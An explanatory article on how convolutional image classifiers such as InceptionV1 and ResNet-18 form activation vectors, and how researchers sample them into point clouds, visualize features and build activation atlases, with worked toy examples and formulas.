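# Neuron activations and what they show about the layers of a convolutional image classifier

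## What is an activation vector?

A convolutional image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of numbers, and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as goldfish, fire engine and Siberian husky. It is a kind of neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. The steps are grouped into layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one place in the picture, with one number for each neuron in the layer.

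Researchers study activation vectors because a classifier's final scores reveal little about how it computed them. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. The vectors for pictures of dog ears may lie close to those for dog snouts or far from them, and the arrangement can change from one layer to the next.

### A filter on a small image

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights. Lay it over one corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it, add up the products and write down the sum; then shift the filter one pixel along and do the same again, until it has covered the whole image. (Strictly speaking this is cross-correlation, as the textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* points out, but the looser name has stuck.)

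Take an image of 4×4 pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

```
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
```

and two filters of 2×2 weights, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges:

```
vertical     horizontal
-1  1        -1 -1
-1  1         1  1
```

A filter k pixels wide fits into an image n pixels wide at n − k + 1 positions, a rule that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives. Here that makes three positions across and three down. At the top left, both filters lie over four zeros, so both sums are 0. One step to the right, the patch has zeros in its left column and ones in its right. The vertical filter gives (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) = 2, and the horizontal filter gives (−1×0) + (−1×1) + (1×0) + (1×1) = 0. After one more step the patch is all ones, and in both filters the positive and negative weights cancel. The rows of the image are identical,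 so the other two rows of positions repeat the first:

```
(0,0) (2,0) (0,0)
(0,0) (2,0) (0,0)
(0,0) (2,0) (0,0)
```

After each sum, the network applies a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. It changes nothing in this example. If the image were mirrored, with the bright side on the left, the vertical filter would give −2 down the middle and the rectifier would change those values to zero, so detecting that kind of edge takes another filter with the signs reversed. Without a nonlinear step like this between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and adding layers would gain nothing.

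A neuron is one filter with its rectifier, applied at every position. The number it outputs at one position is an activation. Its activations for one image form a grid, or channel, and people often use "neuron" and "channel" interchangeably. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) instead uses "neuron" for one filter at one position, so a single channel holds many neurons.

Stacked together, the two grids form a 2×3×3 block of numbers called the activation tensor. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives its general shape as c × n × m, for c channels and nm positions. A slice containing one channel at all positions shows where a feature occurs. For example, the vertical-edge channel is 0, 2, 0 in every row. A slice containing all channels at one position describes what occurs there and is called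 the activation vector, or spatial activation. At each position in the middle column, it is (2, 0).

The activation space of this layer is a plane with one axis per neuron. Six of the nine vectors are at the origin and the other three are at (2, 0). If the bright pixels had the value 0.5, those three would move to (1, 0), in the same direction but half as far from the origin. A patch whose only bright pixel is at the bottom right gives (1, 1). The two numbers together distinguish a corner from both kinds of straight edge, even though neither filter is a corner filter, which is a good reason to read the vector as a whole.

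### From filters to a label

A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. A filter has a separate grid of weights for each input channel, and the network adds the results into one number per position, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes. Later layers work the same way. A second-layer filter added to the toy example would have four weights for the vertical-edge channel and four for the horizontal-edge channel, and could respond to a pattern such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one. In a real network, a filter in a deep layer combines the outputs of hundreds of earlier neurons.

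Each convolution shrinks the grid slightly. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a 240×240 image that ten layers of 5×5 filters would reduce to 200×200, a loss of 30%. To prevent this, designers usually surround the grid with a border of zeros, called padding, so vectors near the edge depend partly on padding as well as the image. Designers also shrink the grid on purpose, for example by moving the filter two positions at a time (a stride of 2) or by using max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window.

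At the end the network averages each channel over all positions and takes, for every class, a weighted sum of the averages. These sums are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The weights start out as random numbers. Training software feeds in a batch of labelled images, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It then repeats the process with the next batch. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses batches of 256 images and up to 600,000 rounds. The labels name only what is in the picture, not which filters the network should learn. If the network develops a filter for edges or ears, it is because that filter lowered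 the error.

### How much of the image a vector describes

An activation's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In the toy example, this is the 2×2 patch under the filter, so changing pixels outside that patch doesn't change the vector. An activation vector therefore describes a patch, while the tensor describes the whole image. Each filter in a second layer of 2×2 filters would cover 2×2 neighbouring positions of the first layer, whose patches overlap and together span 3×3 pixels.

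For a plain stack of L layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the receptive field as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width and $s_l$ the stride of layer $l$. Each layer adds $k_l - 1$ steps, and a step is worth as many pixels as the product of all earlier strides. A stride of 2 near the input thus doubles what every later layer adds.

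Much of the research on activation vectors uses one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, which they won, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). After a few ordinary layers, it has nine blocks, named 3a to 5b (or "mixed3a" to "mixed5b"). Each block runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side, along with a pooling branch, and joins their outputs into one longer vector. In block 3a, this gives 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 neurons. The table lists each block's size, taken from the paper's layer list, and its receptive field, calculated with the formula along the widest path, which goes through the 5×5 filters.

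| Block | Neurons | Grid | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 256 | 28×28 | 59 |
| 3b | 480 | 28×28 | 91 |
| 4a | 512 | 14×14 | 171 |
| 4b | 512 | 14×14 | 235 |
| 4c | 512 | 14×14 | 299 |
| 4d | 528 | 14×14 | 363 |
| 4e | 832 | 14×14 | 427 |
| 5a | 832 | 7×7 | 587 |
| 5b | 1,024 | 7×7 | 715 |

One image yields 196 activation vectors at layer 4c, each with 512 numbers. From layer 4b onward, the receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel input image, so a vector at 4c may no longer describe just a patch of the image.

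An activation vector in a deep layer is best read as describing a patch of the image with some of its surroundings mixed in. Pixels near the centre of its receptive field have many more paths through the network to the activation than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A pixel 100 places from the centre cannot affect the vector at layer 3a, but it can at 4c, usually weakly.

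### The networks and their training images

InceptionV1's published error rate is 6.67%, the share of images for which none of its top five guesses was the correct class. That figure comes from the winning entry, which combined seven networks and 144 crops of every image. One network with one crop, which is closer to what people study when they examine activations, had an error rate of 10.07%. Szegedy and colleagues also attached two temporary classifiers at 4a and 4d during training and removed them afterwards. These were partly meant to make the middle layers better at telling classes apart, so class structure halfway up InceptionV1 may be partly due to them.

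The last stretch of the network is simple enough to write out. If $h_p$ is the activation vector at position $p$ of block 5b, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the final layer's weights and constant for class $c$, then

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} w_c \cdot h_p$$

Each of the 49 vectors at 5b contributes to every logit independently of the others. In earlier blocks, a vector's effect also depends on its neighbours, because more rectifiers and pooling steps follow. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses a linear approximation for those blocks.

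ResNet-18 is the other network that recurs in this research. Kaiming He and colleagues designed it with one convolution followed by four stages, which go from 64 neurons on a 56×56 grid to 512 neurons on a 7×7 grid. Each block of two convolutions computes a correction F(x) to its input x. A shortcut connection, the network's distinctive feature, adds x to F(x) channel by channel, and the sum is rectified and passed on. Much of one block's activation tensor can therefore carry over into the next. The shortcuts hardly change accuracy at 18 layers, where the top-1 error on ImageNet is 27.88% with them and 27.94% without. At 34 layers, they reduce the error from 28.54% to 25.03%.

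ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, sorted into categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. It held 14.2 million images by August 2014. "Trained on ImageNet" nearly always means trained on the competition subset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered candidate images from image search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. ImageNet is still a standard dataset, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports over 76,000 citations of the original paper.

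In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds in the final list but only three classes of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. People still appear in many of the photographs. Training on this set therefore strongly favours neurons that respond to fur and snouts, and it can also favour neurons that respond to faces, which help the network recognise things people wear and hold.

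CIFAR-10 is much smaller. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten equal classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For *TopoAct*, a paper on a tool for exploring activations, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 93.24% accuracy. That network has the same layout as the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet but different weights, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

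### Numbers without units

The activation tensor at a layer is that layer's representation of the image. It describes the image in terms of what the layer's neurons respond to, which discards some information and makes other information explicit. In the toy example, the all-dark patch and the all-bright patch both become (0, 0), so no later layer could use that vector alone to distinguish them. The edge, which is a relation between neighbouring pixels in the image, becomes a single number.

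A reader can interpret (2, 0) because the two filters are shown on the page. A trained network's activation vectors can't be read this way, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes them as lists of "unitless numbers". The order of the entries is arbitrary, because shuffling a layer's neurons and rearranging the next layer's weights to match leaves every logit unchanged. The scale of each entry is arbitrary too, since one could double a neuron's output and halve the weights applied to it. First-layer filters are easier to interpret because their weights apply to pixels, so one can view them as small images. But a filter at 4c has weights on the 512 neurons of 4b, which also need explaining.

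An activation value of 3.7 in some channel of a middle block can't be interpreted without linking the channel back to images. Someone has to collect the image patches that activate the channel strongly, or generate images that do, and look for one thing they have in common, if there is one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used generated images to find several channels in InceptionV1 that respond to floppy ears, with slight differences in the ear's droopiness, length and surroundings.

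## How do image patches become a point cloud?

A single activation vector is one point in activation space, so it has no shape and cannot show which patches a layer places close together. Researchers therefore collect many vectors from one layer and treat them as a point cloud. They choose a layer with c neurons, run N images through the network up to that layer, take p vectors from each activation tensor, and stack the vectors as rows. In the notation of Purvine and colleagues, the result is a table with Np rows and c columns.

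For TopoAct, Rathore and colleagues ran 300,000 images through InceptionV1. Block 4c produces 196 vectors per image, for a total of 58.8 million vectors, or about 120 gigabytes at four bytes per number. They kept one vector per image, about 0.5% of the total. One vector per image is 0.13% of the total at block 3a, where the grid is 28×28, and 2% at block 5b, where it is 7×7. Any map or graph built from the point cloud depends on how these vectors were chosen.

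### Rules for choosing positions

Different rules can pick quite different vectors from the same image. The table shows which vectors the main rules pick from the 4×4 toy image, with its bright right half as the foreground.

| Rule | Vectors taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 1 | (0, 0) two times in three, otherwise (2, 0) |
| All positions | 9 | (0, 0) six times, (2, 0) three times |
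| Largest norm | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Most foreground | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Most background | 1 | (0, 0) |

The foreground rule returns zeros because the patch with the most bright pixels lies entirely inside the bright area, where there is no edge to detect.

The atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses one random position per image, away from the edges of the grid, where padding affects the vectors. TopoAct uses the same rule. On average, a random draw represents each feature in proportion to the area it covers. The code released with the atlas picks the row like this, and the column in the same way:

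```
n_x = np.random.randint(1, vec.shape[1])
```

Rows are numbered from 0, and `randint` never returns its upper limit, so on a 14×14 grid this line gives a number from 1 to 13. It skips the first row but not the last. At 4c, 25 of the 169 positions it can pick, about 15%, are on the bottom or right edge. At 5b, 11 of 36 are. If the published atlases came from the same code, they avoided only half the border. The code also saves each vector without its position or image, so nobody can trace a point back to its patch.

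Taking the vectors at all positions avoids random sampling. Purvine and colleagues tried both methods and got similar branching patterns in their mapper graphs. Taking all positions also suits small datasets. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses all 49 vectors per image from the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional classifier. Its roughly 8,000 training photographs give about 392,000 vectors, more than TopoAct got from 300,000 images, though they all come from pictures of aircraft.

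Sharma used the vectors to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions. This training can use a great many vectors, and much of the recent work on how to sample them comes from research on sparse autoencoders. Most of that work studies vision transformers, which cut an image into patches at the start and exchange information between the patches at every layer. The number of vectors taken from each image varies widely. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used every patch vector from 1.3 million images, while *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) took two random ones per image for one set of experiments. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained on only 50,000 images because each supplied 280 vectors.

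For persistent homology, which records the distances at which pieces, loops and holes appear in a cloud, Purvine and colleagues needed much smaller samples, because the computation is expensive. From each of 1,000 images they took the vector with the largest Euclidean norm:

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_c^2}$$

This avoids filling a small sample with patches to which the layer barely responds. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) notes that most positions in that network produce small activations, for example on backgrounds. Gorton drew ten positions per image, with probability proportional to the size of the activation, which made weakly responding patches rarer but did not exclude them.

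A patch with a large activation norm isn't necessarily interesting. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found that in some ResNets, the images with unusually large norms were those with plain white or blue backgrounds. In vision transformers, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) traced the largest norms to patches that closely resemble their neighbours, often in uniform backgrounds, and *DINOv3* (2025) found them in patches of sky. Norms also depend on each neuron's scale, which is arbitrary, so rescaling a single neuron can change which position has the largest norm.

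Purvine and colleagues tried another rule to see how objects and their surroundings appear in activation space. They separated foreground from background pixels with an automatic segmentation tool, counted how many of each fell in every position's effective receptive field, and kept the one or five positions with the highest counts. On CIFAR-10 they used GrabCut, an older algorithm. It worked less well on the detailed backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, so they used DeepLabV3, a trained segmentation network, there. The rule depends on accurate segmentation, and it separates foreground from background less clearly in deeper layers. In the last layers, a "background" vector may have most of the object in its receptive field.

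### What the rows leave out

The rows don't include the patches' positions in the image, so a cloud can show that a layer separates wheels from windows, but not that the wheels were below the windows. Storing an image number and coordinates with each row solves this if the sample includes all positions. If the sample has only one vector per image, the relations between that image's patches are lost.

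A row also depends on what surrounds its patch. *A Patch is More Than a Token* (2026) examines the same physical patch in transformers under different crops, scales and surroundings, and treats the resulting vectors as a family instead of a single representation. Convolutional networks have a milder version of this problem because their deeper vectors mix in information from around the patch.

Drawing one random position per image can easily miss small features. TopoAct used 300 images per class, and excluding all four edges of the 14×14 grid leaves 144 positions. A feature that occurs in only one class and covers two of those positions would be drawn about 300 × 2/144 ≈ 4 times. TopoAct and Purvine's group both used the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, and their settings require at least five points within a chosen radius of a point to form a cluster. This feature would therefore usually form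 no cluster of its own, even if the layer represented it perfectly.

Taking all positions would catch it 600 times, but those vectors aren't independent. Neighbouring positions at 4c are 16 pixels apart and their receptive fields are 299 pixels wide, so the fields share about 95% of their width (the pixels with strong influence overlap less). A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the cost. If vectors from the same image have correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average, the sample is worth

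$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Np}{1 + (p-1)\rho}$$

independent vectors. With $\rho = 0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration, TopoAct's 58.8 million vectors would be worth about 2.9 million. However many positions one adds, the figure can't exceed $N/\rho$, here 3 million. Beyond some point, new images are worth more than new positions. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shuffled patch vectors before training to reduce correlations due to location, which helps the training but doesn't make the sample any more varied.

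Dependence between vectors from the same image can also create clusters. One photograph with a large area of clear sky could supply dozens of nearly identical vectors, enough for DBSCAN to form a cluster. With one vector per image, every cluster of five has to come from five images. The top-five foreground rule can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because the five positions with the most foreground are often adjacent.

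### A patch of sky labelled "airplane"

Researchers often colour the points by class to see whether the classes separate. The labels belong to whole images, so each point gets the label of the image it came from. In Purvine and colleagues' data, a patch of empty sky is labelled "airplane" if there is a plane elsewhere in the picture, and "bird" if there is a bird.

These mismatches must be common. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) cut 96,051 tight crops around objects in ImageNet pictures, which on average covered only 33% of the picture. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) estimated that 8% of the random crops used in standard training miss the labelled object completely. Only 23.5% share with the object's bounding box more than half of the area the two cover together.

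*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) tested how much of the label each last-layer vector contains by applying the classifier's final weights to each vector separately. In ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, at least one position overlapping the object's box gave the correct class in 94.3% of images, but only 33.7% of all such positions did. In ConvNeXt, 58.3% of these positions gave the correct class. These percentages are rough because the boxes are coarse and the final weights were trained on averaged vectors.

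Background vectors can indicate the object's class. ResNet-50 gave the correct class for at least one position outside the box around the object in 34.5% of images, and still did so in 28.7% after Karjauv blanked out the object. In EfficientNet, another convolutional classifier, the figure fell from 55.3% to 24.6%. So some background vectors carry the class because the surroundings are typical of it, and others because the object lies within their receptive field. Karjauv cautions that blanking out part of a picture also makes it unlike anything in training. Purvine and colleagues found that background vectors separate by class in the last two layers they plotted. They took this as a sign that background pixels matter, but the separation could partly come from objects within the vectors' receptive fields.

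Each vector inherits its label from the image it came from, so the label may not describe what the patch shows. Sky patches from images with ten different labels may form one cluster, and a cluster in which every patch has the same animal label may contain only the grass the animals stand on.

### One row per patch or one row per image

Another common arrangement of the same activations unfolds each image's whole activation tensor into one row. The table then has N rows and c·n·m columns, or 100,352 numbers per image at layer 4c. Each point in this cloud is an image, and the distance between two points depends on which features appear at which positions.

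In the toy example, moving the vertical edge one pixel to the right shifts the vectors (2, 0) from the middle column of the grid to the right-hand one. The patch cloud doesn't change, but the two images' unfolded rows have no nonzero entry in common, so they are at right angles, as if the images were unrelated. The patch table is suited to studying which kinds of patch a layer distinguishes, and the whole-image table to studying which images it represents similarly.

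*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) used both methods to compare layers. It unfolded each whole image into one row to compute CKA, a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, and stacked all positions as separate rows for two other measures. Stacking requires the rows of the two layers' tables to correspond, but the positions in a 14×14 grid don't match one-to-one with those in a 7×7 grid. When grid sizes differed, the paper averaged each channel over all positions.

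Averaging gives a third table, with N rows and c columns. It has the same shape as a table of one patch per image, but the toy image's row becomes (2/3, 0), a vector that doesn't occur at any of its positions. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that averaging removes all spatial structure. For tasks that depended on left and right, it averaged half of the image instead. The loss of information can be large. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) used transformer activations to predict electrical brain signals of people looking at pictures. Averaged vectors reached peak correlations of about 0.5, and keeping all the patches raised this to about 0.65, though some of the gain may come from having many more numbers to predict with.

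A compromise is to take a weighted average of the patches. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, gave more weight to patches near the centre and to those resembling the concept they were looking for. This suits a search for one known concept, but it would be a poor way to survey a layer because the weights favour what the researcher expects to find.

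### How many points are enough?

The atlas used one million vectors per layer. Its makers found that 100,000 were often sufficient, but they don't give a criterion, and a sample large enough for a readable map may be too small to show a rare feature or a thin loop. Rathore and colleagues say they could not verify that 300,000 vectors are enough to approximate the underlying space. No sample could fill a space of 512 dimensions, since even two points per axis would require 2⁵¹² vectors. Sampling can work only because real activations occupy a small part of the space, and nobody knows in advance how complicated that part is.

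One can check how much the results depend on the sample by drawing new ones. Purvine and colleagues repeated their persistent homology measurements on ten random batches of 1,000 images, and the standard deviation of the distances between layers stayed below 17% of the mean. This suggests that the distances don't vary much with the images drawn, but 1,000 points may still not capture every structure in a layer, because all ten samples could miss the same rare one.

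A cloud contains only the activations that the chosen images produce, so a layer may represent things that never appear in it, and adding more points from a narrow set of images won't fix this. The atlas's makers sampled from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise. The cloud therefore reflects the training set's proportions. Of the 1,000 classes, 118 are dog breeds, so roughly 12% of the points come from pictures labelled as dogs. A different dataset would give a different cloud from the same weights, and the makers suggest using atlases this way to inspect unfamiliar collections of images.

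### Distances between the points

Most methods for studying a point cloud depend on the distances between points, and the scale of those distances varies between layers. Rathore and colleagues set DBSCAN's radius for each layer from the distances between points and their fifth-nearest neighbours. In InceptionV1, the radius rose from 830 at 3a to 1,750 at 4a, then fell to 260 at 5b. They also built graphs with a fixed radius of 1,000 for every layer. At 5b, this is almost four times the adapted radius, large enough to merge groups that the adapted radius would keep apart. At 4a, it is so short that many points would count as outliers.

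The radius also depends on the sampling rule. At layer 15 of their ResNet-18, Purvine and colleagues used a radius of 4.22 for random positions and a smaller one, 2.50, for all positions, as expected because points in a denser cloud have closer neighbours. They used 8.50 for the top foreground position and 8.19 for the top background position, even though those clouds have exactly as many points as the random one. A difference between two graphs can therefore come from the radius as well as from the patches.

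Another problem is that distances between points can become nearly equal in high dimensions. If every coordinate were an independent draw from the same bell curve, the distances between pairs of points in a plane would vary by about 52% around their mean. In 512 dimensions they would vary by about 3%, and a point's nearest neighbour would be hardly closer than its farthest. Real activations aren't independent, because neurons tend to respond together. Rathore and colleagues worry that norms might also vary little, but the norms they measured in InceptionV1 had a reasonably large spread, with long tails.

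Angles are a common alternative to distances because they ignore the overall strength of a response. But after a rectifier no activation is negative, so all the vectors lie in one corner of the space and point in broadly similar directions. If the entries were rectified draws from a bell curve centred on zero, two unrelated vectors in a wide layer would have a cosine similarity of about 1/π, or 0.32, instead of 0. Subtracting the average vector from every row, as Sharma did before training, removes this shared component. Wybitul and colleagues instead subtracted the average response to a plain grey image, to leave what was specific to the picture.

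## How can a million activation vectors be turned into a readable map?

People can't plot a million vectors directly in 512 dimensions or make sense of them as a list. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues introduced the activation atlas, a map of such vectors, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An algorithm places the vectors on a flat page so that similar ones usually end up close together. A synthetic image in each region of the page shows what the vectors there have in common. These images come from feature visualization, a technique that works on one vector at a time.

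### Making an image for one vector

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels until the image produces the desired activations. The search starts from random noise. Software runs the noise through the network, works out for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would help, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. For a single neuron with activation $f$, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

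$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Take the vertical-edge filter from the toy example and a patch of nearly grey noise:

```
before       after one step
0.5  0.6     0.4  0.7
0.4  0.5     0.3  0.6
```

The activation starts at −0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.2. The gradient is the filter's weights, −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so a step of 0.1 darkens the left pixels, brightens the right ones and raises the activation to 0.6. After a few more steps, the pixels reach their limits of 0 and 1, and the patch becomes a sharp vertical edge.

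This simple version doesn't work for deeper layers. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the usual reference for the technique, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert found that the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly. They suspect that strided convolutions and pooling are partly responsible, because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The problem is milder in early layers because the gradient passes through few layers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) used a bare version of the method to get clear images from early convolutional layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. These images looked much like those from classifiers.

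Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image by a small random amount before every step is an effective way to reduce noise. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops exciting the neuron once it moves, while an eye or a leaf still excites it. Olah and colleagues also let the search adjust the strengths of waves of different widths instead of separate pixels, and treat colours as independent mixtures of red, green and blue. This makes fine noise less likely to dominate, without changing which images score highest. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels also removes noise, but it weakens real edges too.

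The most realistic images come from searching only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate photographs, but then nobody can tell which details the classifier responds to and which the generator added. Carter and colleagues used random transformations instead of a generator, so their images look strange, but everything in them comes from the classifier or the transformations.

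Searching real photographs for patches that excite a neuron would be easier than synthesising an image, but a synthetic image can leave out things that merely occur alongside the feature. A synthetic image can also mislead by showing only one extreme example. The synthetic image for neuron 143 of block 4a looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all shared a fur texture. Real photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

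### Why the angle counts for more than the length

An activation vector involves every neuron in the layer, so the search needs a score that covers all of them. If $v$ is the target vector and $h$ is the activation vector of the image so far, the usual score is the dot product $h \cdot v$. The atlas uses

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n} = (h\cdot v)\,\cos^n\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. With $n = 0$ this is the plain dot product, and larger values of $n$ penalize vectors that point in the wrong direction more heavily.

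In the toy layer, a corner gives (1, 1). The table shows how three patches score when the corner is the target.

| Patch | $h$ | Score, n = 0 | Score, n = 1 | Score, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vertical edge | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Corner at half brightness | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dot product gives the corner and the edge the same score, so the search might return an edge. In a layer with 512 neurons, the search could also raise the score by strongly activating a few easily activated neurons without matching the rest of the target. The proportions between the neurons' activations are more informative about the feature than the vector's length, which in the toy example changes with brightness alone.

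A score based only on angle has the opposite weakness, because it would be as high for a barely visible corner as for a strong one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses such a score, $h \cdot v / \lVert h \rVert$, with random transformations to visualize directions for concepts such as cars and horses. Carter and colleagues found that whitening, which rescales activation space so that the activations spread equally in every direction, can also improve the images. They say they don't fully understand why.

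### Linking a vector to a class

A feature visualization shows what a vector may represent, but not which class it supports. For that, the atlas uses attribution, an estimate of how much the vector adds to a class's logit $z_c$:

$$A_c = h \cdot \nabla_h z_c$$

The gradient $\nabla_h z_c$ lists how quickly the logit rises as each neuron's activation increases. The attribution is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

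This is exact at block 5b because the logit is a linear function of the activations there. The attribution at position $p$ is that position's term in the sum, $w_c \cdot h_p/49$.

Rectifiers and pooling lie between the earlier blocks and the logits, so the gradient is reliable only for small changes. Suppose an activation $a$ affects a logit only through a later neuron that outputs max(0, a − 3). If $a$ is 4, the slope is 1 and the attribution is 4, but removing the activation would lower the logit by only 1. If $a$ is 2, the attribution is 0, although doubling the activation would raise the logit by 1.

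Max pooling creates another problem. The gradient goes only to the largest activation in each window, even when another is nearly as large. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which used this kind of attribution before the atlas did, divides the gradient among all the activations in a window according to their size. The atlas does the same, which makes the results less noisy, but they are no longer based on the network's true gradient. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* considers attribution between neighbouring layers well founded and attribution from deep layers to the output fairly consistent, though it acknowledges evidence against many attribution methods.

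If a tile in a middle-layer atlas is labeled "lemon", slightly strengthening the activations in that tile would, on average, raise the lemon score. The image patches that produced those activations don't have to contain lemons. In early layers, the attributions are so small that the top class is close to arbitrary.

### A grid of images for one photograph

Before mapping a million activation vectors, one can visualize all the vectors from a single photograph. *Activation Grids*, a code notebook published with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, does this for a picture of a dog and a cat. It makes a small image for each of the 196 activation vectors at block 4d and arranges the images in a 14×14 mosaic. Each tile shows what the layer represents at that place in the photograph. In the toy example, each tile in the middle column would show a vertical edge. The other tiles would be blank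 because their vector, (0, 0), has no direction for the search to use.

The mosaics show edges in early blocks and object parts in later ones. Because each tile mainly shows the direction of its activation vector, a weak response can look as vivid as a strong one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* corrects for this by making each tile's area depend on the vector's length.

Separate searches can also give confusingly different results for similar vectors, such as one dog snout facing left and its neighbour facing right. The notebook solves this by sorting the vectors into six overlapping groups and building each tile partly from images shared within its group. This makes the mosaic easier to read, but some of the resemblance between tiles comes from the shared images rather than the network.

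### Placing the vectors on a page

A mosaic of one photograph places each activation vector at its position in the picture, but vectors from a million photographs have no shared picture and need a new layout. The two common methods for making one are t-SNE and UMAP, which both try to keep each vector's nearest neighbours close to it on the map.

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning distances into probabilities. For each pair of points, $p_{ij}$ is high if they are close in the original space compared with their other neighbours. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. The method then scatters the points on a page, computes a similar probability $q_{ij}$ from their positions there, and moves them to reduce

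$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing close neighbours far apart on the page adds much more to $C$ than placing distant points close together, so the method gives much more weight to preserving neighbourhoods than to preserving the gaps between them. Because $q_{ij}$ falls off slowly with distance on the page, moderately distant points have room to spread out instead of crowding into the centre.

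*UMAP* (2018) introduced the newer method, Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space and gives the closest ones the strongest links. *Topological Data Analysis in smart manufacturing* (2023) describes the next stage as a force-directed layout, in which linked points attract each other and other points repel each other. The most important setting is the number of neighbours. According to *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025), UMAP is faster than t-SNE and preserves large-scale structure better.

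Carter and colleagues used UMAP to lay out the activation vectors of whole layers in two dimensions. They drew a square grid over the resulting 2D layout and averaged the original activation vectors in each cell. They then made a feature visualization of each cell's average and labeled the cell with the class that had the highest average attribution. With a 20×20 grid, a million vectors would average 2,500 per cell.

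Averaging can produce features that aren't in the data. If half the patches in a cell of the toy layer were vertical edges, with vectors (2, 0), and half were horizontal edges, with vectors (0, 2), their average would be (1, 1). The tile would show a corner, although none of the patches contained one. The risk grows as the vectors in a cell become less similar.

### What the atlases of InceptionV1 show

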